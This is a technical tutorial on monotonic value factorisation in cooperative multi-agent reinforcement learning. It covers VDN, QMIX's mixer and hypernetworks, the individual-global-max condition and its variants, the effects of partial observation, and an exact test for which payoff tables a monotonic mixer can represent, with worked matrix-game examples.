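# Monotonic value factorisation in multi-agent reinforcement learning: the individual-global-max condition and the joint values it leaves out

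## Joint action values and how they are split between agents

Multi-agent reinforcement learning studies how several decision-makers, called agents, learn by trial and error in a shared environment. In the cooperative case, every agent receives the same reward, a single number measuring the whole team's performance, and the aim is to maximise the total reward over time. Coordinating self-driving cars with traffic signals is one example. Cooperation is difficult because agents must often act separately, each with only a partial view of the situation, while the reward depends on their combined actions.

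Value factorisation is a popular family of methods for this problem. During training, a learning algorithm estimates the value of the team's joint action from separate scores, one per agent. After training, each agent chooses its actions using only its own score. QMIX, the best-known of these methods, requires that the team's value never fall when one agent's score rises. This restriction makes learning fast and makes it safe for agents to act separately, but it rules out some team values. Whether that matters depends on the task.

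### One reward, separate observations

The standard model is the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. Amato (2026), in *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, defines it by a set of agents, a set of states, each agent's possible actions and observations, transition and observation probabilities, a shared reward function, a horizon and a discount factor. At each step, the environment is in a state that the agents might not see. All agents act at once, and their combined choice is the joint action. The state and joint action determine the team's reward and the probability of each next state. Each agent then receives its own observation. A reward that arrives t steps later is multiplied by γ^t, where the discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1.

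A single observation can leave out information an agent needs, so an agent normally chooses actions based on its history, the record of its own past actions and observations. A policy is a rule that maps a history to an action, and a joint policy consists of one policy for each agent.

Amato gives the worst-case complexity of finding the best joint policy in finite problems as essentially doubly exponential. If every agent could see the full state, the problem would reduce to single-agent reinforcement learning over joint actions, and each agent could carry out its part of the chosen joint action.

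### Learning a value for each joint action

The joint action value, Q(h, a), is the expected discounted team return when agents with histories h take the joint action a and then follow a given policy. A central controller would need only these values for the best policy, since it could look up the current histories and take the joint action with the highest value.

Q-learning estimates such values from experience. Suppose the team takes joint action a at histories h, receives reward r and arrives at histories h′. The update is

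Q(h, a) ← Q(h, a) + α (y − Q(h, a)), where the target is y = r + γ × (the highest Q(h′, a′) over all joint actions a′).

The learning rate α sets how far each update moves the estimate towards the target. If the current estimate is 5, the reward is 1, γ is 0.99 and the best estimate at the next step is 6, then the target is 6.94, and a learning rate of 0.1 moves the estimate from 5 to 5.194. The target is "bootstrapped", meaning only r comes from the environment and the rest comes from the learner's own current estimates. An error in the estimates at h′ therefore carries over into the estimates at h.

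Deep Q-learning replaces the table of values with a neural network and uses gradient descent to reduce the squared difference between target and estimate. To make learning more stable, it draws training batches from a replay buffer of past experience and computes targets with a target network, an older copy of the network that is updated only occasionally.

The learner also has to try actions that look bad at the moment. It usually does this through epsilon-greedy exploration, in which an agent picks a random action with probability ε and otherwise picks the action it scores highest. Rashid, Samvelyan and colleagues (2018), who introduced QMIX, let each agent make this random draw independently and lowered ε from 1.0 to 0.05 over the first 50,000 time steps. An agent with k actions picks its top-scoring one with probability 1 − ε + ε/k. With eight agents, ten actions each and ε = 0.05, the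 probability is 0.955 for each agent and about 0.69 that all eight do so together. Even late in training, at least one agent does not take its top-scoring action in roughly three steps out of ten.

Applying all this directly to joint actions is difficult because there are so many of them. Eight agents with ten actions each have 10⁸ joint actions, so finding the "highest Q" in the target means searching 100 million values at every update. If each agent could search its own ten actions separately, only 80 values would be needed. The difference is much larger in the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge, which Rashid, Samvelyan and colleagues (2020) present in *Monotonic Value Function Factorisation for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. The challenge is a set of small battles in the video game StarCraft II in which each agent controls one unit. In the largest battle, 27 marines face 30 enemy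 marines. Each agent has 36 actions: four moves, a stop action, a no-op for when its marine is dead, and one attack per enemy. Together the agents have about 10⁴² joint actions, but only 972 individual ones.

### Central training, separate action

A full table of joint action values would have a second problem even if someone could compute it. Looking up a value requires every agent's history, but during execution each agent has only its own.

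Most current methods use centralised training and decentralised execution. During training, typically in a simulator, the algorithm may use the true state and every agent's history and action. During execution, each agent chooses its action from its own history alone. Amato (2024), in *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution*, traces the idea back through planning research to work on team decisions in the 1950s, and notes that, to his knowledge, nobody has formally defined it. In practice, the term covers any use in training of information that the agents will lack during execution.

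Two simpler approaches avoid the split between training and execution, but both have problems. One treats the team as a single large agent. Sunehag, Lever and colleagues (2017) found in *Value-Decomposition Networks For Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning* that this failed even on fairly simple two-player tasks, where it could produce what they call a "lazy agent". Once one player learns something useful, the other's experiments mostly lower the team's reward, so the second player learns to do nothing. They compare it to a football team whose weaker striker stops shooting because its shots usually go wrong.

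In the other approach, each agent runs Q-learning alone on the team reward. An agent then receives rewards that its teammates caused and that it cannot explain from its own observations. Its teammates also change their behaviour as they learn, so the environment keeps changing from its point of view, and the convergence guarantee of single-agent Q-learning no longer holds.

### VDN: adding up utilities

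Sunehag and colleagues proposed a middle course, the value-decomposition network, or VDN. It approximates the joint action value by a sum:

Q(h, a) ≈ Q₁(h₁, a₁) + Q₂(h₂, a₂) + … + Qₙ(hₙ, aₙ).

Each term in the sum is the output of one agent's neural network, which takes only that agent's history as input. No agent has its own reward. Training compares the sum with the bootstrapped target and backpropagates the error through the sum into every agent's network.

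The individual terms are utilities, which score each of an agent's actions but do not estimate an expected return. Adding 100 to all of agent 1's utilities and subtracting 100 from all of agent 2's would leave the sum unchanged. Both agents would also choose the same actions as before, because each agent's choice depends only on the order of its utilities.

Each agent's action appears in just one term, so the sum is largest when every term is largest. A central controller maximising the sum would therefore choose the greedy joint action, in which each agent picks the action with its highest utility. This joint action can be found using the 80 scores instead of the 100 million.

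A sum of per-agent values assumes that an agent gains the same amount from switching actions whatever the others do. Suppose two agents each choose A or B, and the team earns 0 if both choose A, 1 if exactly one chooses B, and 8 if both choose B. Switching from A to B then adds 1 when the partner plays A and 7 when the partner plays B. The sum with the smallest squared error gives each cell of the payoff table its row average plus its column average minus the overall average. The row and column averages are 0.5 and 4.5, and the overall average is 2.5, so the fitted values are −1.5 when both choose A, 2.5 when exactly one chooses B, and 6.5 when both choose B. The fit still identifies the best joint action but underestimates its value, giving 6.5 instead of 8.

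That error would be harmless on its own, but Rashid and colleagues showed in 2018 that it can lead agents to a worse choice when this table is the second step of a two-step game. At the first step, agent 1 chooses between a branch that leads to the table and one that gives a reward of 7 whatever the agents do next. Trained VDN agents valued the cell where both choose B at 6.51 instead of 8. The bootstrapped target passed this error to the first step, where they valued the branch leading to the table at about 6.35 and the other at about 6.94, so they chose the reward of 7. QMIX learned the correct value of 8.00, and its agents obtained that reward.

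### QMIX: a learned monotonic mixer

QMIX keeps the utilities but replaces the addition with a neural network, called the mixer, which combines the agents' utilities into one joint value, Qtot, during training. The only constraint on the function the mixer learns is that it must be monotonic, meaning that the slope ∂Qtot/∂Qᵢ is zero or more for every agent i. Monotonicity is enough to ensure that the agents' separately chosen best actions are also jointly best. Son, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *QTRAN*, named this agreement between individual and joint choices the individual-global-max condition.

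At each step, each agent first computes a utility for each of its actions, using a network that takes in its current observation and last action. The network has a recurrent layer between two fully connected layers, and the recurrent layer carries forward a 64-number summary of the agent's history. All agents share one set of weights, but each agent's input also includes its identity so that agents can behave differently.

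The utilities of the actions the agents actually took go into the mixer. It has one hidden layer of 32 units. With q for the list of utilities,

Qtot = w₂ · ELU(W₁q + b₁) + b₂.

ELU, the exponential linear unit, leaves a positive input x unchanged and maps a negative one to eˣ − 1, so it increases everywhere. The entries of W₁ and w₂ are non-negative. By the chain rule, the derivative of Qtot with respect to any one utility is a sum of products, each of a weight from w₂, a slope of ELU and a weight from W₁. None of these factors can be negative, so the derivative can't be either. The biases b₁ and b₂ can take any sign because they shift values without making any slope negative.

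A mixer with a single hidden unit can fit the example that the sum could not. Give both agents a utility of 0 for A and 7 for B, and let Qtot = ELU(q₁ + q₂ − 7) + 1. Qtot is then e⁻⁷, or about 0.001, if both choose A, 1 if only one chooses B, and 8 if both do. Because the ELU is nonlinear, an agent's switch from A to B can add about 1 when the other agent chooses A and 7 when the other chooses B.

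The hidden units use ELU instead of the more common ReLU because ELU still passes gradients when its input is negative. With non-negative weights, negative utilities tend to produce negative inputs to the hidden units. A ReLU would turn those inputs into zero, and no gradient would reach any of the agent networks.

QMIX trains separate networks, called hypernetworks, to compute the mixer's weights and biases from the true state of the environment, which is available during training. The hypernetworks for W₁ and w₂ take absolute values as their last step, which keeps the weights non-negative. For eight agents, the hypernetworks together produce 321 numbers per state: 256 first-layer weights, 32 second-layer weights and 33 biases.

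The mixer uses hypernetworks because the joint value must be monotonic in the utilities but not in the state. If the state were an extra input to the mixer, the non-negative weights would force the joint value to rise with every state feature, including the enemy's health. A hypernetwork instead uses the state to set the mixer's weights, so the joint value can depend on the state in any way while remaining monotonic in the utilities.

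The two QMIX papers describe slightly different hypernetworks. In the 2018 version, a single linear layer followed by the absolute value generates each set of weights. The 2020 version has two layers, with a ReLU between them and 64 hidden units. In both versions, a linear layer generates the first bias and a two-layer ReLU network generates the last. The difference does not affect the monotonicity constraint, but anyone reproducing a result would need to know which version it came from.

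Training minimises the squared error over a batch of stored experience:

The loss is the sum over the batch of (y − Qtot(h, a, s; θ))², where y = r + γ max_{a′} Qtot(h′, a′, s′; θ⁻).

Here s is the state, θ stands for the parameters of all the networks, and θ⁻ for those of the target network. Because the mixer is monotonic, computing the maximum in y doesn't require a search over the 100 million joint actions. Each agent finds its own best next action, and the mixer runs once on the resulting utilities.

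In the StarCraft experiments, the agents play an episode, each choosing actions epsilon-greedily from its own utilities. The algorithm adds the episode to a buffer of the latest 5,000, draws 32 episodes from the buffer at random, and updates the agent networks and hypernetworks together in one gradient step. It copies the current parameters to the target network every 200 episodes. For the 2020 experiments, Rashid and colleagues also specify Double Q-learning, a standard guard against overestimation in which the current network selects the next actions and the target network estimates their values.

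The gradient that reaches an agent's utility is the overall error multiplied by the mixer's slope with respect to that utility. In VDN that slope is always 1, so every agent's utility receives the same gradient. In QMIX the slope can differ between agents and between states. After training, the mixer and its hypernetworks are no longer needed, and each agent keeps only its own network.

### Two payoff tables

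Researchers use one-step matrix games to test what a mixer can and cannot express, because a bad result in StarCraft could also come from partial observations, unlucky exploration or errors in the bootstrapped targets. In a matrix game, there is one state, the agents choose once and simultaneously, the team receives the payoff in the matching cell, and the game ends. With no next step, the target y is just the reward. When payoffs are not random, the payoff table gives the true joint action values, as *Weighted QMIX* (Rashid, Farquhar and colleagues, 2020) points out. Setting ε to 1 during training also rules out uneven exploration as a cause of bad results, since every joint action is then equally likely.

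The penalty game comes from Son and colleagues, who trained VDN and QMIX on it in this way for 20,000 steps. Rows are agent 1's actions and columns are agent 2's.

| Penalty game | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 8 | −12 | −12 |
| **B** | −12 | 0 | 0 |
| **C** | −12 | 0 | 0 |

The team gets its best outcome only when both agents choose A. If an agent chooses A rather than B, the team's payoff rises by 20 when the partner plays A, but falls by 12 when the partner plays B or C.

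The matching game, from *Weighted QMIX*, is smaller and has no penalty.

| Matching game | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| **A** | 1 | 0 |
| **B** | 0 | 1 |

This game has two best joint actions, both agents choosing A or both choosing B, and neither letter is better on its own. Agents that settled on the same letter during training earn 1, while agents that each flip a separate coin earn 0.5 on average. In both games, how an agent ranks its own actions depends on what its partner does, so no monotonic mixer can reproduce either table exactly.

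## The individual-global-max condition

The individual-global-max condition, or IGM, links a joint action value to a set of utilities. Son and colleagues define it with argmax, which stands for the action that gives a function its highest value. Utilities Q₁, …, Qₙ satisfy the condition for a joint action value Q at joint history h = (h₁, …, hₙ) if

argmax_a Q(h, a) = (argmax_{a₁} Q₁(h₁, a₁), …, argmax_{aₙ} Qₙ(hₙ, aₙ)).

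The left side is the joint action a central controller would choose if it knew every agent's history and could search all joint actions. The right side is the greedy joint action, which the agents can find separately. Son and colleagues call a task factorisable if its joint action value meets the condition at every joint history. Agent 1's utilities depend only on h₁, so the same utilities must satisfy the condition whatever its teammates have seen. This requirement adds no restriction in a one-step game with a single history, but it becomes the main difficulty once agents observe different things.

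Whether the condition holds also depends on which joint value is on the left-hand side. When Son and colleagues trained VDN on the penalty game, agent 1 learned utilities of −2.29, −1.22 and −0.73 for A, B and C, and agent 2 learned −3.14, −2.29 and −2.41. Agent 1 therefore chooses C and agent 2 chooses B, which also gives the highest sum, −3.02. The utilities satisfy the condition for this learned sum but not for the payoff table, where C and B earn 0 and the best joint action, both agents choosing A, earns 8. When researchers write that VDN or QMIX satisfies IGM, they mean that the agents' separate choices maximise the mixer's output, not necessarily the true joint value.

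### Safe choices and cheap targets

The condition does two jobs. During execution, the agents' separate choices together form the joint action that the learned value ranks highest.

During training, the greedy joint action also gives the highest next-step value, which is used in the bootstrapped target. Baisero, Liu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Fixing Incomplete Value Function Decomposition for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* that the computation needed to find this action grows linearly with the number of agents instead of exponentially.

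If the condition fails, this shortcut returns the value of a joint action other than the best one, so the target can be too low. Suppose a step with no reward leads to the penalty game, the learner already knows the payoff table, and both agents' utilities are highest for B. With γ = 0.99, a full search would give a target of 0.99 × 8 = 7.92, while the shortcut gives 0. The team would then prefer any alternative worth more than 0 and might never return to the penalty game and correct the mistake.

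QMIX avoids this mismatch because monotonicity guarantees that its output satisfies the condition. QTRAN, which Son and colleagues proposed, has no such guarantee. It learns the joint value in a separate network without a monotonicity constraint and computes the target at the utilities' greedy joint action. Extra loss terms encourage that action to maximise the learned joint value. Until it does, the targets can be too low in this way.

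### Only the ordering counts

The condition constrains each agent's utilities very little, because all that matters is which action has the highest utility. In the penalty game, if both agents have a utility of 1 for A and 0 for B and C, both choose A, the team earns 8, and the condition holds for the true payoff table. These utilities don't reflect the −12 penalties, and the order of B and C doesn't matter.

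For actions A, B and C, QTRAN learned utilities of 3.84, −2.06 and −2.25 for agent 1, and 4.16, 2.29 and 2.29 for agent 2. The game is symmetric, yet the agents' utilities for B differ by more than 4. The difference is harmless because A has the highest utility for both agents.

Monotonicity is a stronger requirement than IGM. IGM fixes only where the joint value is highest, while a monotonic mixer also restricts the values of all the other joint actions. No monotonic mixer can reproduce the penalty game's payoffs, for example, even though utilities that satisfy IGM for that game are easy to write down. Son and colleagues describe additivity and monotonicity as sufficient for IGM but more restrictive than necessary.

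### Ties

The definition above treats argmax as a single action. If several actions tie for best, argmax is a set, and researchers have compared the resulting sets in two ways:

- **Equality:** argmax Q₁ × … × argmax Qₙ = argmax Q
- **Inclusion:** argmax Q₁ × … × argmax Qₙ ⊆ argmax Q

The left side of each line is a Cartesian product, the set of all joint actions formed by taking one top-scoring action from each agent. Baisero and colleagues use the equality version, in which this set must equal the set of best joint actions. *Breakthrough the Suboptimal Stable Point in Value-Factorization-Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Tao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses the inclusion version, in which every joint action in the product must be a best joint action, but the product may omit some best joint actions.

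Inclusion is enough both for choosing actions and for computing the target. However the agents break ties, they choose a best joint action, and its value is the maximum used in the target. Equality also requires every other best joint action to maximise the agents' individual utilities, including those the team doesn't need.

Tao and colleagues chose inclusion because a joint value can have more maxima than the utilities do. Suppose a mixer gives agent 2's utility a weight of zero, so that Qtot = Q₁, and both agents' utilities favour A over B. Agent 2's action then doesn't affect Qtot, so (A, A) and (A, B) tie for best, but maximising each utility gives only (A, A). QMIX permits this because its slopes can be zero, so its constraint guarantees only inclusion. Equality would follow if the joint value always rose when a utility rose.

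The two versions differ on the matching game, whose best joint actions are (A, A) and (B, B). For equality to hold, each agent's set of top-scoring actions must contain both A and B, since each appears in a best joint action. But the combinations then include (A, B) and (B, A), which give a reward of 0, so no utilities can satisfy the equality version. In general, equality requires the best joint actions to form a product set, meaning that replacing one agent's action in a best joint action with that agent's action from another must always give a best joint action. The inclusion version is satisfied in the matching game if both agents have a utility of 1 for A and 0 for B.

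Fu, Yu and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting Some Common Practices in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, proved that no factorisation satisfying the individual-global-max condition can represent the XOR game, which is the matching game with one agent's action labels swapped. The team receives a reward of 1 if the two agents choose different actions and 0 otherwise. If an agent scores one of its actions above the other, every best joint action must include the higher-scoring one, which excludes one of the two joint actions that earn 1. If both agents score their actions equally, all four joint actions must tie for best, although two of them earn 0.

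Fu and colleagues also fitted three mixers, VDN, QMIX and QPLEX, to the game's payoffs, weighting all four cells equally. QPLEX is designed to represent every joint value that satisfies the condition. All three had an average error above zero across six random seeds.

They conclude that value factorisation may fail to learn the best policy here, but the theorem rules out only an exact fit, and agents can earn the full reward without one. If (B, B) gave a reward of 0.999 in the matching game, (A, A) would be the only best joint action, and utilities favouring A would satisfy the equality version. A mixer that can represent every joint value satisfying that version can therefore get arbitrarily close to the original table. If QPLEX retains a substantial error, it must come from its training or network size.

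Agents that act independently cannot mix the two solutions at random. Playing (A, A) half the time and (B, B) the other half requires them to correlate their choices, which no set of utilities can make them do. Fu and colleagues propose a policy in which each agent sees the actions that earlier agents have chosen. This policy can play both solutions, but the agents must broadcast their actions during execution.

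They also show that policy gradient methods, which adjust action probabilities directly, can learn one of the XOR game's two solutions if each agent has its own policy, but not if both agents share one. A shared policy that chooses the first action with probability α has an expected reward of 2α(1 − α), which never exceeds 0.5. This limit arises because sharing a policy makes the agents identical, while the game requires them to act differently. In the matching game, a shared policy that always chooses A earns 1.

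### Full observation

The individual-global-max condition can be met if every agent can work out the full state from what it observes and each state has a single best joint action. Each agent's utilities can then depend on the state, with a value of 1 for its own part of the best joint action and 0 for every other action. With these utilities, the greedy joint action is the best joint action in every state.

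With full observation, the condition never rules out optimal play, because this construction works for any payoffs, including penalties much larger than those in the penalty game. If several joint actions tie, the agents can agree in advance on a rule for choosing one, such as taking the first alphabetically, and the inclusion version then holds as well.

Son and colleagues similarly write that matrix games "always satisfy" the condition. They trained QTRAN on 310 random games with three actions per agent and payoffs between 0 and 1, and it learned the best joint action in every one. Exact ties are very rare among such payoffs. But "always" is too strong under the equality version of the condition, since the matching game is a counterexample.

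A learner cannot use this construction to find the utilities, because it starts from the best joint action, which the team is still trying to discover.

### A bit that only one agent sees

Partial observation makes the condition a real restriction. In a one-step game, for example, a coin flip sets a bit to 0 or 1. Agent 2 sees the bit, but its only action is to wait. Agent 1 sees nothing and must guess the bit. The team earns 1 if agent 1 is right and 0 otherwise.

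| Hidden bit | Agent 1 names 0 | Agent 1 names 1 |
|---|---|---|
| **0** | 1 | 0 |
| **1** | 0 | 1 |

The joint history includes what agent 2 saw, so each row has a unique best joint action. The condition requires agent 1 to score "0" above "1" when the bit is 0, and "1" above "0" when the bit is 1. But agent 1 has the same history in both cases and therefore the same utilities, so no utilities satisfy the condition at both joint histories, in either version.

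The payoffs are the same as in the matching game, but chance now picks the row, so the agents can no longer settle on one row and column. A central controller would earn 1 every time, while the best that separate agents can do is 0.5. A better mixer can't raise that limit because agent 1 never receives the information it needs.

The condition can also fail without lowering the team's return. Suppose agent 2 first shows agent 1 a red or green card. If it always shows red for 0 and green for 1, agent 1 can name the bit correctly every time. The task still fails the condition, which covers every joint history, including those in which agent 2 showed red when the bit was 1. After a red card, agent 1's best answer therefore still depends on the bit, which it can't see. A failure affects the team's return only if it occurs at histories the agents actually reach.

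*Rethinking Individual Global Max in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Hong, Jin and Tang, 2022) describes the general problem. It calls an agent's observation insufficient if the state can change while the observation stays the same, and a decomposition lossy if, in some state, the best joint action differs from the agents' greedy joint action.

Hong and colleagues' proof compares two states that look the same to every agent. The greedy joint action must be the same in both, so a lossless decomposition is possible only if the states share a best joint action. They consider this impossible in practical applications, but that claim is too strong because many hidden details don't affect what an agent should do. Their formal result is weaker and correct. Whenever observations are insufficient, there are joint values that no set of utilities can decompose without loss.

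How much this lowers performance depends on the task. Hong and colleagues reduced the agents' sight range in StarCraft to zero, so that each agent knew only its own attributes and available actions. QMIX still won 98.3% of battles on 8m, an easy map with eight marines on each side. On 3s_vs_5z, a harder map where three ranged units face five melee units, it won 1.9%.

### How the loss spreads through training

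A missing observation can also distort the values of earlier steps. Suppose QMIX trains on the hidden-bit game with uniform exploration. Its mixer receives the true state, including the bit, so it can combine the utilities differently for each bit. In the closest fit, agent 1's utility is higher for one answer, say "0". When the bit is 0, the mixer can then fit the values of both answers exactly, with 1 for "0" and 0 for "1". When the bit is 1, an exact fit would require a higher value for "1" than for "0", which monotonicity forbids. The closest fit then has a slope of zero and gives both answers a value of 0.5.

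The value of agent 1's greedy choice is therefore 1 in one case and 0.5 in the other, for an average of 0.75. But always naming 0 actually earns 0.5 on average. Suppose that, at an earlier step, the team can either enter this game or take a guaranteed reward of 0.6. With no discounting, the bootstrapped targets are 0.75 for entering the game and 0.6 for taking the reward, so the team enters the game and loses 0.1 on average.

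Hong and colleagues express this build-up as a sum. If decomposition adds an error e_dec(k) at step k, and all other causes add e_other(k), the total error at step t is

Σ_{k ≥ t} γ^{k−t} [e_dec(k) + e_other(k)].

With γ = 0.99, decomposition errors of the same size and sign at every step could add up to almost 100 times the size of a single error over a very long episode. Errors of opposite signs would partly cancel.

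The proposed remedy keeps the decomposition error out of the bootstrapped targets. Expert agents are trained first, with utilities that use the full state, so missing observations cause no loss at this stage. Learner agents, which see only local observations, are then trained to imitate the experts using DAgger, in which the experts provide the right answers for situations that the learners themselves reach. The decomposition error then enters once, during imitation, instead of at every step.

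With sight range zero, this raised QMIX's average win rate over six StarCraft maps from 47.8% to 68.9%, and its win rate on 3s_vs_5z from 1.9% to 43.9%. QPLEX's average rose from 41.0% to 63.1%. The gains were smaller when agents could see further. These results are good evidence that the training scheme helps, but weaker evidence for the explanation, since win rates don't measure errors in the targets. Experts that see everything might also help by finding good strategies sooner.

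Imitation can teach a poor policy when the expert sees information that the learner lacks. For each local observation, the learner's ideal score for an action is the share of matching states in which the expert chooses that action. Suppose agent 1 in the hidden-bit game can also pass for a guaranteed reward of 0.9, while a correct answer still earns 1 and a wrong one earns −10. The expert sees the bit, so it always answers correctly and never passes. The learner doesn't see the bit, so its scores are 0.5 for each answer and 0 for passing. It therefore guesses and earns (1 − 10)/2 = −4.5 on average, whereas passing would have earned 0.9.

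### When the mixer sees the state

Hong and colleagues test the utilities against a joint value that depends on the state, while Son and colleagues use one that depends on the joint history. The results can differ when the state includes information that no agent has. Suppose neither agent sees the bit in the original game. There is then just one joint history, and both answers have an expected return of 0.5, so utilities that score them equally satisfy Son and colleagues' condition. By Hong and colleagues' test, the decomposition is still lossy, because the best answer differs between the two states. But even agents that shared everything they knew could do no better than guess, so splitting the decision between them does not reduce the expected return.

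Baisero and colleagues note that the versions of QMIX in PyMARL, PyMARL2 and JaxMARL, three common code libraries for multi-agent learning, all give the mixer the true state. The learned joint value is then a function Q(h, s, a) of the history, the state and the joint action. The original condition applies to Q(h, a), which leaves out the state, so by itself it doesn't establish anything about what these programs compute.

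Marchesini, Baisero and colleagues (2024), in *On Stateful Value Factorization in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, supply a version that does apply, known as stateful IGM:

argmax_a E_{s|h}[Q(h, s, a)] = (argmax_{a₁} Q₁(h₁, a₁), …, argmax_{aₙ} Qₙ(hₙ, aₙ)).

E_{s|h} is an average over the possible states, weighted by how likely each one is given the joint history. The averaging comes before the maximisation, and this order can change which action is best. In the game with the option to pass, naming the bit correctly is best in each state. But if neither agent sees the bit, either answer is worth −4.5 averaged over the two states, and passing is worth 0.9. Stateful IGM therefore requires agent 1 to favour passing, the best choice given what it knows. A condition applied to each state separately would require agent 1 to favour the correct answer in each, which it can't do without knowing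 the bit.

Averaging helps only with information that the whole team lacks. If agent 2 sees the bit, the joint history already determines the state, so there's nothing to average over and the hidden-bit game still has no suitable utilities.

Marchesini and colleagues prove that QMIX satisfies the stateful condition for its own Qtot. The agents' utilities don't depend on the state, and the mixer is monotonic in them for every state, so the same greedy joint action maximises Qtot in every state and therefore also maximises any weighted average of Qtot over states. They prove the same for QPLEX, and conclude that giving either mixer the state does not in itself add bias.

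This guarantee of consistency comes from the mixer's lack of flexibility. In the game with the option to pass, the true best action changes with the bit, and QMIX cannot represent this change if neither agent sees the bit. Marchesini and colleagues acknowledge this, noting that the mixer's existing restrictions are broad enough to absorb any bias the state might cause. Their proof method does not carry over to Weighted QMIX, a variant that gives some joint actions more weight in the loss. The original analysis of Weighted QMIX assumes that every agent observes the full state, and Marchesini and colleagues knew of no extension to partial observation.

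They also tested whether the state is useful to the mixer. In SMACLite, a lighter version of the StarCraft challenge, they replaced it with random noise or a vector of zeros. On one map, where returns range from 0 to 20, tuned versions of QMIX averaged 15.8 with the state, 14.5 with noise and 14.7 with zeros. QPLEX averaged 16.2, 18.0 and 18.3 respectively, although its score with the state was uncertain by about 2 points. Before this extra tuning, noise had made QMIX much worse. Neither substitution affects the guarantee, because a mixer with non-negative weights keeps the same greedy joint action wherever those weights come from.

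## Which joint values a monotonic mixer can represent

A monotonic mixer's output always satisfies the individual-global-max condition, but the monotonicity that guarantees this also prevents the mixer from representing some payoff tables. For tables with finitely many actions, an exact test determines which ones the mixer can represent.

### Raising one utility at a time

Rashid and colleagues prove the guarantee by changing one agent's action at a time. Take any joint action (a₁, …, aₙ), and let aᵢ* be the action with agent i's highest utility. If agent 1 switches from a₁ to a₁*, its utility rises or stays the same. The other inputs to the mixer f do not change, so monotonicity gives

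f(Q₁(a₁), Q₂(a₂), …, Qₙ(aₙ)) ≤ f(Q₁(a₁*), Q₂(a₂), …, Qₙ(aₙ)).

Agent 2 then switches to a₂*, which again cannot lower the joint value, and so on through agent n. The team ends at the greedy joint action, so its value is at least as high as the starting one's. This holds from any starting point, so no joint action has a higher value than the greedy one. For example, in the mixer that fits the payoffs 0, 1, 1 and 8, the joint value is about 0.001 when both agents choose A, rises to 1 when agent 1 switches to B, and rises to 8 when agent 2 also switches.

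Rashid and colleagues state the result as an equality between the set of joint actions that maximise the joint value and the set in which each agent's action maximises its own utility. Their argument proves only that the first set contains the second, because the joint value can stay flat when a utility rises.

### An exact test

A monotonic mixer can reproduce a payoff table Q if and only if each agent's actions have a ranking that holds whatever the other agents do. This means that for any two actions x and y of agent i, either Q(x, a₋ᵢ) ≥ Q(y, a₋ᵢ) for every combination a₋ᵢ of the other agents' actions, or Q(y, a₋ᵢ) ≥ Q(x, a₋ᵢ) for every a₋ᵢ.

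Every table that a monotonic mixer reproduces must pass this test. Let x and y be agent i's two actions, with x's utility at least as high as y's. If agent i switches from y to x while the others keep their actions, only agent i's input to the mixer changes, and it does not fall. Because the mixer is monotonic, its output cannot fall either, whatever the others' actions are.

The other direction requires building a mixer for any table that passes. If action x is at least as good as y against everything, and y is at least as good as z, then x is at least as good as z, so each agent's pairwise rankings form a single order, possibly with ties. The agent's worst action gets a utility of 0, the next one up gets 1, and so on, with tied actions sharing a number. Tied actions are each at least as good as the other against everything, so their payoffs are identical. The utilities therefore determine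 the payoff, and the mixer can output it.

This defines the mixer only at whole-number utilities. Linear interpolation between neighbouring points, one agent at a time, extends it to the utilities in between. The slope with respect to any agent's utility is then a weighted average of payoff differences between neighbouring actions in that agent's order. These differences are all non-negative, so the slope is too.

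A table fails the test as soon as it contains one reversal, where x beats y against one combination of the others' actions and y beats x against another. Rashid and colleagues give the intuition that QMIX cannot perfectly represent a joint value if an agent's best action depends on what the others do at the same time. That is correct, but a reversal between two poor actions is enough:

| | A | B |
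|---|---|---|
| **A** | 10 | 9 |
| **B** | 2 | 1 |
| **C** | 1 | 2 |

Agent 1, whose actions are the rows, should choose A whatever its partner does. Which of B and C ranks higher depends on the partner's choice, so no monotonic mixer can reproduce the table exactly. Agents using a monotonic mixer may still choose the best actions, even though it gets some of the values wrong.

### Related definitions

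Tao and colleagues define a monotonic payoff in the same way. An action is at least as high in the order as another if its payoff is at least as high against everything the other agents do, and a joint value is monotonic if every pair of an agent's actions has such an order. One of their examples shows why the order in which a table lists the actions doesn't matter:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
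| **A** | 8 | 9 | 7 |
| **B** | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| **C** | 5 | 6 | 4 |

The values rise and fall along every row and column, but each agent's actions keep the same ranking whatever the other agent does. From best to worst, the order is A, C, B for agent 1 and B, A, C for agent 2. Sorting the rows and columns by these rankings gives 9, 8, 7 in the first row, 6, 5, 4 in the second and 3, 2, 1 in the third.

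Under partial observation, Tao and colleagues apply their definition to each joint history separately, so the hidden-bit game from earlier counts as monotonic even though QMIX cannot represent its joint value. Agent 1's answers have a clear ranking for each value of the bit, but the ranking reverses when the bit changes. For QMIX, an agent's ranking must stay the same whatever the other agents do or have observed, and whatever else about the state reaches the mixer but not the agent.

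Tao and colleagues also define an "ideal QMIX", which always finds the best possible monotonic fit. Their formal constraint requires that when an agent switches actions, its utility and the joint value never move in opposite directions. Taken literally, this allows any table of joint values, because an agent with equal utilities for all its actions can never violate it. The constraint also needs to require that equal utilities produce equal joint values. QMIX meets this requirement automatically, because its mixer receives no information about the agents' current actions except their utilities. Tao and colleagues' worked examples also meet it.

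Measurement theory and decision analysis have a closely related notion, preferential independence, for choices that differ in several attributes. An attribute is preferentially independent of the rest if a person ranks its levels the same way whatever levels the other attributes take. For example, size is preferentially independent for someone who prefers a larger flat to a smaller one at every rent and in every district. In a payoff table, agents correspond to attributes and their actions to levels.

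The usual version of preferential independence is slightly stricter than the test for monotonic mixers, because two levels that tie in one context must tie in all of them. Suppose the team earns 1 if either of two agents acts and 0 if both wait. Acting adds 1 when the partner waits and nothing when the partner acts. Acting is never worse, so this table passes the test for monotonic mixers, but it violates preferential independence because acting and waiting tie only when the partner acts. Rashid and colleagues describe the joint values QMIX can represent as those with utilities that are higher for one action exactly when the joint value is higher. Read strictly, that would also exclude this table. The stricter requirement corresponds to mixers whose output always rises when a utility rises, but QMIX also allows the output to stay flat.

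### Why both running games fail

Both games contain a reversal. In the penalty game, it is between A and either of the other actions. B and C have identical payoffs, so there is no reversal between them. In the matching game, the reversal is between A and B.

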